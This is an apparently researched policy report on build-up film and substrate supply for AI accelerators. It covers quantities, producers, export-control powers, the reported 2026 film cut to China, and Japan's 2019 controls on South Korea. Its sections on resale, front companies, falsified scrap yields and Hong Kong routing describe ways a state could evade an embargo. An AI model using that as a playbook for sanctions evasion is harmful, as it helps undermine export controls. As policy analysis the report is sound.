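Accelerators need host processors and switch chips, which also use build-up film. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 Blackwell accelerators to 36 central processors and 18 switch chips. The older eight-accelerator Hopper server typically has two central processors and four switch chips. Both come to 0.75 supporting chips per accelerator. The network between racks adds about 0.08 per accelerator, since a standard three-tier network of 64-port switches needs five switch chips for every 64 accelerators.

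If each of these chips has a substrate like Hopper's, the substrates add 0.044 square metres per accelerator and bring the total for a million accelerators to about 380,000 square metres. If their substrates are closer to Blackwell's, the total is about 460,000 square metres. Some of this would not be new demand, because a state could take server processors from its existing production.

### Comparison with world output

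Figures for world film output by area are scarce and poor. The website PolicyRisk lists, without a source, an annual capacity of about 10 million square metres for Ajinomoto's main plant at Kawasaki. If that figure is right, a million accelerators and their supporting chips would use about 4% of the plant's annual capacity.

Prices give a rough check. Palliser estimates that film makes up less than 0.1% of the price of a Blackwell accelerator, which it puts at $30,000 to $40,000, so each contains at most $40 of film. At 0.14 square metres per accelerator, the film would cost no more than about $290 per square metre. DRI, which publishes market summaries in Japanese, values the world film market at $514 million in 2024. At $290 per square metre, that would buy 1.8 million square metres, and the price was probably lower, so world consumption was probably higher. The figure of 10 million square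 metres would imply a price of about $51 per square metre, which is consistent with the $290 limit but doesn't confirm the figure.

DRI puts mainland China's share of film consumption at 13.9% by volume, compared with 41.9% for Taiwan and 27.1% for Japan. Ajinomoto must know the world total precisely, but the estimates here range from 1.8 million to 10 million square metres. China's share would be 250,000 square metres with the lower total and 1.4 million with the higher. A Chinese programme to build a million large accelerators a year would need about one and a half times the country's film with the lower total and about 27% of it with the higher.

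### Diverting film from other products

A state that could no longer import film could divert it to AI accelerators from PC processors, ordinary servers and network equipment. Palliser estimates that AI servers accounted for 20% of Ajinomoto's film sales in fiscal year 2024 and forecasts 45% for 2026. The share for all other uses would therefore fall from 80% to 55%.

If China's mix is similar and it consumes 1.4 million square metres, other products would use 0.77 to 1.1 million, and a million accelerators with their supporting chips would take between a third and a half of that. The lower end seems more likely, because AI film costs more per square metre, so its share of area is smaller than its share of sales. A programme of 100,000 accelerators would need to divert only 3 to 5% of the film used by other products, which a government could probably manage with little disruption. Three million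 accelerators would use all of it. If China consumes only 250,000 square metres, diverting all the film from other products would supply roughly 360,000 to 530,000 accelerators.

The film in one large accelerator would insulate about 15 PC processors. A government racing to build AI chips might well accept fewer new laptops in order to make more of them.

The harder problem is the grade of film. Palliser describes Ajinomoto's GL type as the de facto standard for AI accelerators. The older GX92 has about four times the dielectric loss, so at 28 gigahertz a trace that could run 5 centimetres in GL could run only 1.2 centimetres in GX92. Or the designer could keep the 5-centimetre length and slow the link from 112 gigabits per second to about 27. GX92 also expands nearly twice as much when heated. So a state could build accelerators with PC film, but they would probably have slower connections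 and crack or bend more often.

Film already bought for network switches would be a better source, since fast switches also need low signal loss, but it might not be a perfect match. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026) describes the film as custom-developed for each customer, so a factory might have to adjust its process to use film made for another customer.

Factories are also less interchangeable than film. Shenwan Hongyuan lists copper lines 8 to 15 micrometres wide for high-performance processors and AI chips, and 15 to 20 for desktop chips. Factories often make the wider lines with a simpler plating process. A plant built for PC substrates might therefore be unable to make accelerator substrates at a useful yield, even if it had spare film.

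Spare capacity in 2026 seems to be mostly in substrates for PCs. QYResearch's *Global ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film) Substrate Market Report, History and Forecast 2021-2032* cites the Japanese substrate maker Ibiden, which cannot meet demand for AI-server substrates, while orders for PCs, general servers and traditional networks are growing more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May ‘26 Edition* (2026) calls the substrates a bottleneck for AI accelerators and central processors, but reports that Taiwanese prices are well below their 2022 peak.

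Film supply tightened during the year. Song reported in August that Ajinomoto's lines were running at almost full capacity and that the company had begun to favour AI and other high-specification products. That is hard to reconcile with the company's assurance in June that it could meet demand through 2030. Favouring these products would leave a state with less ordinary film to divert. A state planning ahead would do better to order low-loss film for its switches and servers while it still could, and later use that film for accelerators.

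## Who makes the film, the substrates and their inputs, and how fast can they expand?

Ajinomoto makes nearly all the film, seven firms make most of the large substrates, and another Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of the special glass cloth in the substrates' cores. Film capacity is cheap to add, but substrate factories cost far more and take years to equip. A state that wanted to stock up before leaving an agreement would have to compete for supplies with Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies.

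### Ajinomoto and its coaters

Ajinomoto puts its share of the film market at over 95%, according to Quartr's investor-briefing summary. Palliser Capital puts it at nearly 100% for high-end AI data centres, where it says no rival has a qualified product. These figures are hard to check independently. DRI estimates the world film market at $514 million, which is about equal to the sales of Ajinomoto's functional materials business in the year to March 2025 (¥77 billion). That business is mostly film, so DRI's estimate may come from Ajinomoto's accounts.

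The business's sales rose 31% to ¥100.7 billion the following year, and its operating profit was ¥54.6 billion, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). A subsidiary, Ajinomoto Fine-Techno, runs the business from plants in Kawasaki, near Tokyo, and Showa, in Gunma prefecture, where a highly automated facility opened in 2025. The subsidiary is buying land for a third plant at Kani, in Gifu prefecture, where construction should start in 2028 and production in 2032.

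Ajinomoto makes the varnish itself and pays other companies to do the rest, including the coating. No public list of the coaters is known. Quartr's summary mentions sites in Japan, China, Taiwan and the United States, but some of these probably provide technical support and make no film. The location of the varnish matters most for an embargo, because coaters can't make the film without it. A coating plant inside the departing state would still give that state trained workers and a machine already tuned for this kind of film.

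Reports differ on how much Ajinomoto is spending. TrendForce's *Japanese Firm Ajinomoto to Invest JPY 25 Billion by 2030* (2025), citing Nikkei, says the company had already spent ¥25 billion over two years and would spend at least as much again by 2030 to raise capacity by 50%. Quartr gives ¥25 billion as the total for 2023 to 2030. TechRadar's *Japanese firm behind ubiquitous MSG is ramping up production of key material* quotes the company's president promising "the same amount or more", which supports the higher total of at least ¥50 billion.

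Either sum is small. Estimates of world film output range from 1.8 million to 10 million square metres a year, so a 50% increase would add 0.9 million to 5 million. A million accelerators and their supporting chips need 380,000 square metres. If the 50% increase costs ¥25 billion, capacity for that much film would cost ¥2 billion to ¥11 billion, or roughly $13 million to $70 million. The full cost is higher because Ajinomoto's partners presumably pay for their own coating machines, and a newcomer would be less efficient. But a government could easily afford even ten times as much. Ajinomoto's position depends on know-how and on customers' reluctance to requalify their products.

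### The substrate makers

| Company | Home | Main sites for these substrates outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Japan | Gifu prefecture; Philippines; Penang, Malaysia |
| Shinko Electric | Japan | Nagano prefecture |
| Unimicron | Taiwan | Taoyuan and Hsinchu |
| Nan Ya PCB | Taiwan | Taoyuan and New Taipei |
| Kinsus | Taiwan | Taoyuan |
| AT&S | Austria | Leoben, Austria; Kulim, Malaysia |
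| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | South Korea | Busan; Vietnam |

Some of these companies also own plants in China, and a few others, such as Japan's Toppan and South Korea's LG Innotek, make smaller amounts. Estimates of market share vary by year and by what they include. In the early 2020s Unimicron usually ranked first, with roughly a fifth of sales of film-based substrates, and the five largest makers (Unimicron, Ibiden, Nan Ya PCB, Shinko and AT&S) together had around three-quarters. These figures are rough, and AI has since shifted sales towards firms that can make the largest packages.

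No reliable ranking exists for accelerator substrates alone, but Ibiden's accounts suggest that it has a large share. Its annual securities report, filed in June 2026, lists sales to Nvidia of ¥122.5 billion in the year to March, up 63% from a year earlier and equal to half of its electronics division's sales. Intel, its largest customer the year before, bought ¥75.3 billion.

Palliser estimates that the substrate costs less than 1% of the price of a Blackwell accelerator, or at most $400. At that price, the roughly $800 million Nvidia paid Ibiden would buy at least two million Blackwell substrates. Some of the money paid for substrates for processors and network chips, but Ibiden alone can probably supply substrates for well over a million accelerators a year. Unimicron also supplies Nvidia.

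A film embargo needs only Japan's cooperation, while one on substrates would also need Taiwan, South Korea and Austria, and probably Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines, where some of the factories are. Japan also has the most influence over substrates. About 86% of the book value of Ibiden's electronics plants is in Gifu prefecture, and in 2025 a group led by the state-backed Japan Investment Corporation bought Shinko.

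### Glass cloth, laminates, chemicals and machines

Ordinary circuit boards contain E-glass, a cheap glass that expands by about 5.5 parts per million per degree. Nittobo's T-glass has more silica and alumina, which roughly halves the expansion and makes the fibres stiffer. It also melts at a higher temperature and is harder to draw into fine, unbroken threads. Trade estimates commonly put Nittobo's share of the supply at about 90%. A competitor needs a furnace suited to the glass, and then has to learn to draw and weave the fibre without broken filaments or bubbles, which would spoil a substrate.

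Laminate makers soak the cloth in resin, stack the sheets and press them between copper foils to make cores. The main ones are Resonac, Mitsubishi Gas Chemical and Panasonic. Palliser's map of the supply chain includes Japanese companies at every stage from glass yarn to finished substrate.

A state could stockpile cores much more easily than film, because core laminate is already cured and keeps for years in a dry store, whereas film needs a freezer and expires. Both stockpiles would be small. If each panel yields 14 good substrates of 10,000 square millimetres, as before, a million accelerators need about 71,000 panels, or 19,000 square metres of core. At 0.8 millimetres thick, that is 15 cubic metres of laminate weighing perhaps 30 tonnes, which would fit on two lorries. The film for the same accelerators would take up only about 30 cubic metres with its carrier and cover sheets. So a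 shortage of glass cloth can limit a growing industry for years, but restricting its supply would be a weak tool against a state that bought cores early.

Production uses up the plating baths and light-sensitive resist quickly, but several companies make each of them. Uyemura, which supplied the chemical copper in Taiyo Ink's recipe, expects demand for substrate plating chemicals to stay strong, according to Quartr's *C.Uyemura & Co (4966) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. Asahi Kasei sells Sunfort, a dry-film resist that workers laminate onto the panel. Yu (2026) reports in *Asahi Kasei to expand Taiwan photoresist film capacity for AI chip packaging* that the company is expanding the Taiwan plant that cuts and processes the film. Resonac makes a competing resist.

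Some of the machines come from very few firms. According to a December 2025 DIGITIMES headline, linked from Sherri Wang's *Ajinomoto's chip film faces supply test as AI demand climbs* (2026), the Taiwanese firm Eternal Precision Mechanics has 95% of the market for the vacuum presses that laminate film. Mitsubishi Electric and Via Mechanics are the best-known makers of laser drills, and Ushio, Screen and Orc make exposure tools. Eternal's share of its market is about as large as Ajinomoto's, but losing Eternal would hurt a state less at first, because an installed press keeps working until it needs a part that nobody local can make. Withholding machines mostly prevents a state from adding production lines, so it would matter most to a state that left with few large-substrate factories of its own.

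### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

PC sales stagnated during the 2010s, and substrate makers added little capacity. The pandemic then raised demand for PCs and servers just as processor designers were moving to larger packages. Fires at a Unimicron plant in Taoyuan in October 2020 and February 2021 worsened the shortage, though the damaged lines seem to have made mainly smaller substrates for phone chips. During 2021 some buyers faced waits of about a year for large substrates, and the heads of Intel and AMD named substrates among the parts holding back their sales.

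Falling demand ended the shortage before most of the new factories opened. PC sales dropped sharply in 2022, and substrate makers soon had too much capacity. Ibiden's total sales fell 11% in the year to March 2024 and took two more years to recover. Taiwanese makers cut back, and DIGITIMES reported in December 2025 that they were only then reversing those cuts.

Two years of scarcity brought little new supply in time, even though Intel and AMD badly needed parts. The industry kept running, and companies rationed what they had. A state cut off from imports would have only its own factories' output to ration, but it could reserve that output for the most important chips.

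### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The present shortage started with glass cloth. AI accelerators need large, flat substrates, which use a lot of T-glass, and phone chips use it too. Palliser reports that Nittobo then raised glass cloth prices by 20% in August 2025, Resonac raised laminate prices by 30% in March 2026, and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical did the same in April. Palliser also cites Morgan Stanley's trade enquiries, which suggested that substrate makers would raise prices by 3 to 5% a quarter in the first half of 2026. Nittobo's main expansion is due to start producing in 2027, so glass cloth will probably stay scarce until then.

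Flora Wang (2026) reports in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, AMD and large cloud companies have reserved ABF substrate capacity through 2028 and want suppliers to plan expansions for 2029 and 2030.

Ibiden's order book is much shorter than that. At the end of March 2026, its electronics division had ¥39.1 billion of unfilled orders, about two months' worth. Long-term contracts and deposits probably account for the difference. Quartr's *Ibiden Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026) reports operating cash flow of ¥193 billion for April to September, against an operating profit of ¥60 billion. Large advance payments from customers would explain that gap.

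This makes it difficult to stockpile imported substrates quietly. A government would have to persuade a supplier to break or stretch its commitments to Nvidia. The supplier would also know what the substrates were for, because each large substrate is custom-made for one chip design. A state with its own factories would do better to buy film and cores and make the substrates at home.

### How long a substrate factory takes

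Companies' announcements give a rough idea of building times. Japanese fiscal years run from April to March, so fiscal 2027 ends in March 2028.

| Factory | Announced or begun | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, Kawama | Announced 2021; begun March 2022 | Volume production in fiscal 2023 | Production now due in stages from fiscal 2027, completion in June 2029 |
| Ibiden, Ono, first phase | Announced by 2023 | Fiscal 2025 | Opened October 2025 |
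| AT&S, Kulim | Announced June 2021 | 2024 | Opened January 2024; volume production about a year later |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Vietnam | Announced December 2021 | Second half of 2023 | Volume production in 2024 |
| Ibiden, Ono, second phase | Begun March 2026 | June 2029 | Under way |
| Ibiden, Penang expansion | Begun February 2026 | June 2029 | Under way |

The AT&S and Samsung factories took about two and a half to three and a half years from announcement to volume production. Ibiden's Kawama factory will have taken more than seven years from the start of work to completion, mainly because Ibiden put up the buildings and then waited for demand to return before equipping them. At the end of March 2025 the factory had no completion date. A year later, Ibiden valued the buildings there at ¥35.9 billion and the machinery at ¥12 million, and 26 regular employees worked on the site.

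Kawama is now a useful test of how fast a company can equip an empty building. In February 2026 Ibiden announced plans to invest about ¥500 billion over three years, including about ¥220 billion for Kawama and ¥280 billion mainly for Ono, according to Japan IR's *(Progress Disclosure) Notice Regarding Capital Expenditure for High-Performance IC Package Substrates* (2026). Ibiden expects the new capacity to start up in stages from fiscal 2027, which would be 14 to 25 months after the decision, with completion at least a year later. The June filing lowered the Kawama total to ¥179.5 billion and listed ¥122.7 billion for Penang, so Ibiden may have moved some of the work to Malaysia.

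A factory that already has its machines can grow faster. Ono had ¥35.3 billion of machinery and 533 regular employees within six months of opening, and Ibiden expects total sales of ¥565 billion in fiscal 2026, up 36% from the year before. Part of that increase comes from higher prices and more expensive products. In a sign of strain, Ibiden's injury rate doubled from 0.30 to 0.60 in the year to March 2026. In its filing, Ibiden blames the rise on more non-routine work and more inexperienced staff as the business expanded.

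Ibiden and Samsung Electro-Mechanics both plan to spend more. Quartr's *Ibiden (4062) Q1 2027 earnings summary* lists ¥151 billion for AI-substrate capacity alongside the October results, some of which may be part of the ¥500 billion plan. Song reports that Samsung Electro-Mechanics will put about $1.2 billion more into its Vietnamese subsidiary. Ibiden aims for sales above ¥1 trillion by fiscal 2030, a target that excludes any additional capacity in a building it calls Cell6, which appears to be Kawama.

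A government in a hurry could order machines before the building was finished and run at a loss while yields were poor. This might cut the time from decision to first output to under two years, or closer to one with an empty building shell like Kawama. It would have to do this before the cut-off, because suppliers of presses, drills and exposure tools would presumably stop delivering at the same time as Ajinomoto.

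### Did the price of film rise?

In May 2026, DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reported that Ajinomoto had told substrate makers to expect the increase in the third quarter. Taiwanese makers confirmed receiving the notice.

A month later Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, the researcher whose team developed the film in the 1990s, seemed to say the opposite. According to Digital Today, he preferred adding capacity to raising prices and thought that raising them only because other materials cost more could damage relations with customers. He left open the possibility of a price increase because the organic solvents Ajinomoto buys were getting more expensive.

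On 6 August an analyst asked whether higher prices had helped profits. Masataka Kaji, the head of investor relations, replied that raw material costs for the film had not risen much and that the company currently had no need to raise prices (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He credited the better margin mainly to sales of more advanced film.

A general 30% increase from July is hard to reconcile with that answer, which Kaji gave five weeks into the quarter. The notice to Taiwanese makers may have covered only certain grades, or Ajinomoto may have softened it after customers objected. The report was at least plausible, because Palliser had publicly demanded in March a rise of more than 30%, and Resonac and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical had just made increases of that size. The customers' confirmation is good evidence that Ajinomoto sent some kind of notice, but Kaji's answer is better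 evidence of what it was charging in August. In November the company raised its forecast again after a record half-year, which is consistent with either account.

The increase would hardly affect accelerator production. Palliser estimates that film makes up about 10% of a substrate's cost, so a 30% rise would add 3% to that cost, or at most $12 per Blackwell accelerator. Waiting times are a better guide to scarcity than price when the only large supplier chooses to charge less than it could, and Palliser reported in March that waiting times had doubled.

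### Is there enough film, and what could extra shifts add?

Song's August report that the lines had been virtually full since the second quarter seems to contradict Nakamura's assurance about supply through 2030, which DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026) also reported. Also in August, James's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (2026) reported a 30% cut in deliveries to mainland China.

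The number of shifts may explain much of the conflict. According to Quartr's summary, Ajinomoto can raise output by moving from one shift to several, so a plant can be full on its current schedule and still have much unused capacity.

One eight-hour shift on five days a week uses 40 of the week's 168 hours. A second shift would double the working time, a third would triple it, and running day and night all week would give 4.2 times as much. Output would rise by less, because workers must clean and maintain the equipment and switch between customers' grades. If those jobs took a fifth of the added hours, a second shift would raise output by 80%.

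Palliser expects film sales to grow by more than 30% a year for two years. If demand grew by 30% a year from 2026 to 2030, it would reach 2.9 times its 2026 level. A 50% larger plant working two full shifts would make three times as much as now, so Nakamura's forecast could narrowly hold. If growth stayed at the pace of April to June 2026, when sales of functional materials rose about 50%, demand would triple by early 2029 and the forecast would fail. However, sales are growing faster than the area of film sold, because customers are moving to more expensive grades.

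The main uncertainty is whether the coating companies have spare capacity. Ajinomoto could hire and train a second varnish crew in a few months, but if the coaters were already working round the clock, they could not use the extra varnish, and it would not keep for long. Some of the planned 50% expansion may also be running already, which would leave less capacity still to be added.

The Gifu plant's opening date probably reflects Ajinomoto's sales forecast more than construction time. The company expanded Kawasaki and Gunma in about two years, and Nakamura said it could open the new plant before 2032 if customers needed it.

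Extra shifts would make it easier for a state to stockpile film before leaving. The 380,000 square metres needed for a million accelerators and their supporting chips are 4% to 21% of a year's world output, depending on the estimate. If a second shift doubled output, Ajinomoto and its coaters could make that much extra film in two to eleven weeks. They would notice the order, though, because each customer's film is custom-made and Ajinomoto has a fair idea of how much each factory uses. A buyer that suddenly wanted an extra year's supply would have to explain why.

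## Can a state be cut off, and what have past cut-offs shown?

The governments of the main supplier countries could stop exports of film and substrates to one country within weeks, although none of them appears to name either product in its export controls. Keeping a ban in place would be harder because the same film goes into ordinary computers, buyers can conceal themselves by ordering through other companies, and the target country can withhold goods that the suppliers need. Some evidence comes from a reported cut in Ajinomoto's deliveries to mainland China in August 2026 and from Japan's 2019 controls on three chip materials sold to South Korea.

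### What export law covers

Japan, the United States, South Korea and Austria base much of their export control on lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Taiwan is not a member but follows the European Union's list, which includes Wassenaar's entries.

In late 2025 those lists did not name build-up film or organic substrates. The closest polymer entry covers certain imide resins, but ABF is mainly epoxy. The entry includes bismaleimide, which some cores contain, but only in forms that can still melt, so it does not cover a cured core. Separate controls aimed at uranium centrifuges may cover very stiff glass yarn such as T-glass, though apparently not the woven cloth.

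The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists "materials and intermediates" among the parts of the chip supply chain that Washington had left open to China. It also says the United States put China-wide controls on advanced packaging tools in 2024. Those controls probably cover machines for stacking and joining chips more than the presses and laser drills in a substrate factory. Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking machine, in force since July 2023, focus on wafer fabrication rather than substrate production.

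| Place | Power it could use | How fast it acted in an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Banned many exports to Russia about three weeks after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act and its list of restricted buyers | Added 601 names, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, in June 2025 |
| United States | Letters to individual companies; emergency economic powers | Letters can take effect on receipt |
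| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Restricted 57 unlisted goods for Russia about a month after the invasion |
| Austria | Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows national controls for public security | The Netherlands used it for lithography machines in 2023, with two months between publication and effect |

Japan matters most because the varnish comes from there. Its government could add film to the control list by amending a cabinet order, which took nearly four months for chipmaking machines in 2023. An emergency ban is quicker. If the cabinet decides that Japan's own peace and security require it, the government can block exports first and ask parliament for approval within 20 days. The trade ministry can also require a licence for a particular sale, but only if it suspects a link to weapons, which an AI chip programme might not have.

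The United States can restrict more of the supply than its share of production suggests. The US government can order the laser company MKS, which also owns the plating supplier Atotech, to stop serving a customer. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2020 rule applies American controls to any firm in the world that uses American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei. That rule might also cover a substrate drilled on an American machine, depending on how the machine is classified, but it is less likely to cover film that a Japanese company designs and makes on Japanese equipment.

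Austria's power is narrower because an Austrian order would not by itself stop AT&S's Malaysian factory from shipping. Malaysia would have to act under its own Strategic Trade Act.

These delays matter less than they seem to, because film is slow to arrive. The broker Zhongtai Securities puts the supply cycle at more than six months (*中泰证券：AI封装升级驱动 供给刚性缺口下国产替代窗口已至*, 中金在线, 2026). If that is right, film that a state ordered on the day it announced its withdrawal would not arrive before Japan had finished even the slower procedure. Film ordered the year before would arrive in time, unless Japan also stopped deliveries under existing contracts.

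### A total ban or a narrow one

PCs accounted for 20% of Ajinomoto's film in fiscal 2025, down from 45% in fiscal 2017, according to company figures in the Zhongtai note. Servers and network equipment accounted for 70%, including many machines that never train or run an AI model. A total ban would therefore affect banks, hospitals and phone networks in the target state as well as its AI programme.

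A ban on film to China would also harm the coalition, because AT&S and several Taiwanese companies make substrates there for foreign customers, and their plants would be idled during a world shortage of substrates. A government could exempt these plants, but they would then be the obvious place for the departing state to seize film.

Exempting civilian products has a worse flaw, because the state could take the film from its PC and server makers and use it for accelerators. If China uses 1.4 million square metres a year, a quota that covered everything except AI servers would, if diverted, be enough for two to nearly three million large accelerators and their supporting chips. To limit a programme of one million accelerators, the quota would have to be so far below normal civilian use that it would be close to a total ban.

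Banning film by grade looks more promising. A ban on film with a dielectric loss below 0.01 at 5.8 gigahertz would block GZ41 and GL, the usual film for accelerators, while leaving GX92 and GX-T31 on sale. PC makers could carry on much as before, but the ban would also hit makers of fast switches and servers, who need low-loss film too.

Suppliers can design around performance limits. When the United States restricted chips by link speed in 2022, Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip to China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ajinomoto already customises film for its customers and could make one that fell just below a limit. A state could also build slower, less reliable accelerators with PC-grade film, so a ban based on film grade would probably reduce the quality of its accelerators more than their number.

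### Resale, front companies and third countries

Enough film for a million accelerators would fit in one refrigerated shipping container, so moving it would be easy. Obtaining it would be harder, because Ajinomoto would notice unusual orders and has no large network of distributors like those through which ordinary chips reach sanctioned countries.

A substrate factory elsewhere could still order more film than it needed and report the difference as scrap. If it claimed a yield of 70% while achieving 80%, it could divert an eighth of its film without leaving a gap in its books. To gather the 380,000 square metres needed for a million accelerators this way, factories would have to process about 3 million square metres, which is more than the lowest estimate of world output. Gathering enough for 100,000 accelerators would require a tenth as much, which one or two large factories might manage.

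Front companies have obtained custom products before. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, after analysts found one of its chips inside a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo denied any link with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that TSMC had made more than two million such chips. A large substrate is also designed for one specific chip, but making a custom product did not protect TSMC, because the buyer gave a false account of whose chip it was.

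American controls have leaked in other ways. Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a government-backed group in 2020, and Honor resumed buying foreign technology because it was not on the American list of restricted firms. Prosecutions can take years, so they do little to help a cut-off meant to gain six months. The software company Cadence sold chip design tools to a Chinese military university from 2015 to 2021 and pleaded guilty only in 2025. The Justice Department began investigating in 2022 whether Applied Materials had supplied SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary, and was still investigating in September 2025.

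Hong Kong is a likely route around a cut-off. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) found a marked rise in Chinese memory exports passing through the city, perhaps to get around trade restrictions, and described the channel as fragile. Those goods were leaving China, but film could travel the other way. A week in warm storage could ruin the shipment, however.

A state can probably get more supply by buying before a cut-off than by smuggling. The Congressional Research Service says that slow US rule-making can give Chinese firms enough warning to stockpile. It also describes antitrust terms from 2020 that require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. A state considering leaving an agreement could seek similar terms from substrate makers when they need its approval for a merger.

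### The reported cut to China in August 2026

On 19 August 2026, James reported in Tom's Hardware that Ajinomoto had told customers in mainland China it would cut their film supply by 30%. The report relayed an earlier account whose origin is unclear, and Ajinomoto does not seem to have commented publicly. In *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*, published a day earlier, Li (2026) called the film the latest pressure point in China's drive for self-reliance.

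Zhongtai's late-November note in 中金在线 gives the most detail. Zhongtai reported that Ajinomoto notified its mainland customers in August and cited an expected capacity shortage. Zhongtai had a reason to emphasize the threat, because it was recommending Chinese film makers to investors, but it gave the less alarming explanation.

A week after James's article, Song reported that AI products were getting priority, which also fits a shortage, although Song did not mention China. Mainland factories mostly make simpler substrates, so they would lose film under that policy even if Ajinomoto had no political motive. If the Japanese government had ordered the cut, an expected shortage would be an odd explanation for it, and no such order is public.

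The argument for a political cause rests on timing and on Ajinomoto's earlier statements. Relations between Japan and China had been poor since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan, and Beijing had since restricted rare-earth exports. Digital Today had also reported Ajinomoto's assurance about supply through 2030, so a shortage two months after that assurance needs explaining.

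The cut would also have done little to relieve a shortage. If mainland China uses 13.9% of the world's film, as DRI estimates, a 30% cut would free about 4% of world supply. With demand growing by 30% a year, that would cover about eight weeks of growth. The cut makes most sense as part of wider rationing in which buyers of ordinary film in Taiwan and South Korea also lost some supply. If they lost none, a political motive would look more likely.

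Shortage is the better explanation on this evidence, though quiet pressure from the Japanese government could have influenced which customers lost out. Ajinomoto might also have wanted to keep its scarce film for Nvidia's suppliers because they are more valuable customers than a Chinese factory making PC substrates, a commercial choice that would have had the same effect as a political one.

Little visible damage had followed by early December. Zhongtai was still describing a threat to supply and an opening for domestic films, a few of which had reached small-batch sales. There do not seem to be reports of a Chinese substrate plant stopping. Fastprint (兴森快捷), a Shenzhen substrate maker, published its half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), two days after James's article. The report declares no risk that would seriously harm the business, but this is weak evidence because Chinese companies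 routinely include that statement.

A 30% cut should not have stopped much accelerator production anyway. The note in 中金在线 estimates world film demand at 14.17 million square metres in 2024, more than the 10 million that PolicyRisk gives for Ajinomoto's main plant. If China's share of demand was what DRI reports, it would have used about 2 million. Losing 30% would leave 1.4 million, enough for 3.6 million large accelerators and their supporting chips. On the lowest estimate of China's use, 250,000 square metres, the remaining film would still be enough for about 460,000 accelerators and their supporting chips. Not all of that film would be the right grade, but a partial cut mainly hurts the users to whom the government gives the lowest priority.

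### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter export rules for three materials sold to South Korea, effective 4 July. The trade ministry could act that quickly because the materials were already on its control list. It ended the blanket licences that had covered many shipments at once and required a separate application for each contract, which could take up to 90 days to review. In August Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

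Japan said it had lost confidence in South Korean export controls. South Korea saw Japan's action as retaliation for a 2018 court ruling that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

The materials were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) for EUV lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a clear plastic for folding screens. The import shares below are approximate and come from South Korean trade figures. Customs categories are broader than the controlled products, so the shares are a better guide to the direction of change than to the exact level of dependence.

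| Material | Japan's share of imports, 2018 | 2022 | First known licence in 2019 | What buyers turned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42% | 8% | Late August (gas), November (liquid) | South Korean makers |
| Photoresist | 93% | 77% | Early August | A partly Japanese-owned plant in Belgium; later a South Korean product |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | 33% | September | South Korean makers; thin glass instead of plastic |

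Hydrogen fluoride was the only one of the three whose supply collapsed. Japan shipped about 2,900 tonnes to South Korea in June 2019, about 480 in July and none in August. South Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan fell from roughly $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020.

Substitutes for Japanese hydrogen fluoride came quickly. LG Display had replaced the Japanese acid in its screen factories by October 2019, about three months after the controls began. By January 2020, the South Korean government had announced that a local company, Soulbrain, could make very pure liquid acid for chips in volume. SK Materials started mass production of the gas in June 2020. These firms had a head start because South Korea already refined hydrogen fluoride and its chipmakers had strong reasons to help with testing.

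Photoresist took much longer to replace. A South Korean EUV resist from Dongjin Semichem passed Samsung's tests at the end of 2021, two and a half years after the controls began, and even then Japan remained the main supplier. The factories never had to do without photoresist, because Japan approved the first shipment within about five weeks and Samsung could buy more from Belgium.

The plastic used in folding screens was easier to do without. Few people were buying these screens in 2019, and Samsung removed much of the need for the plastic in February 2020 by releasing a folding phone that used very thin glass instead.

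No chip factory is known to have stopped because of the controls. South Korean chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019, from $127 billion to $94 billion, mostly because of a drop in memory prices that began in late 2018. Samsung and SK Hynix had too much memory in stock, so a shortage of materials would have been more dangerous during a boom.

Build-up film resembles photoresist more than hydrogen fluoride. A laboratory can measure an acid's purity, and an acid that is pure enough will usually work. Film and photoresist are secret mixtures that a factory can judge only by running them through its own process, so photoresist's two and a half years is a more sensible comparison than hydrogen fluoride's three months. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea could still buy Japanese photoresist, which made replacing it less urgent. A state with no imports at all would spend more and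 accept worse results, but it would also have to work without foreign partners.

Japan's special controls led South Korean companies to replace most Japanese hydrogen fluoride before Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after relations improved. A government that threatens to withhold film gives every customer a reason to fund a second supplier, so the threat is likely to be most effective the first time.

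### Retaliation

Cutting off film supplies would cost Ajinomoto little. China's 13.9% share of its functional materials sales would be about ¥14 billion a year, or $90 million, and other customers would readily buy the film. The governments involved could easily afford to compensate the company, but would find it harder to deal with any retaliation by the departing state.

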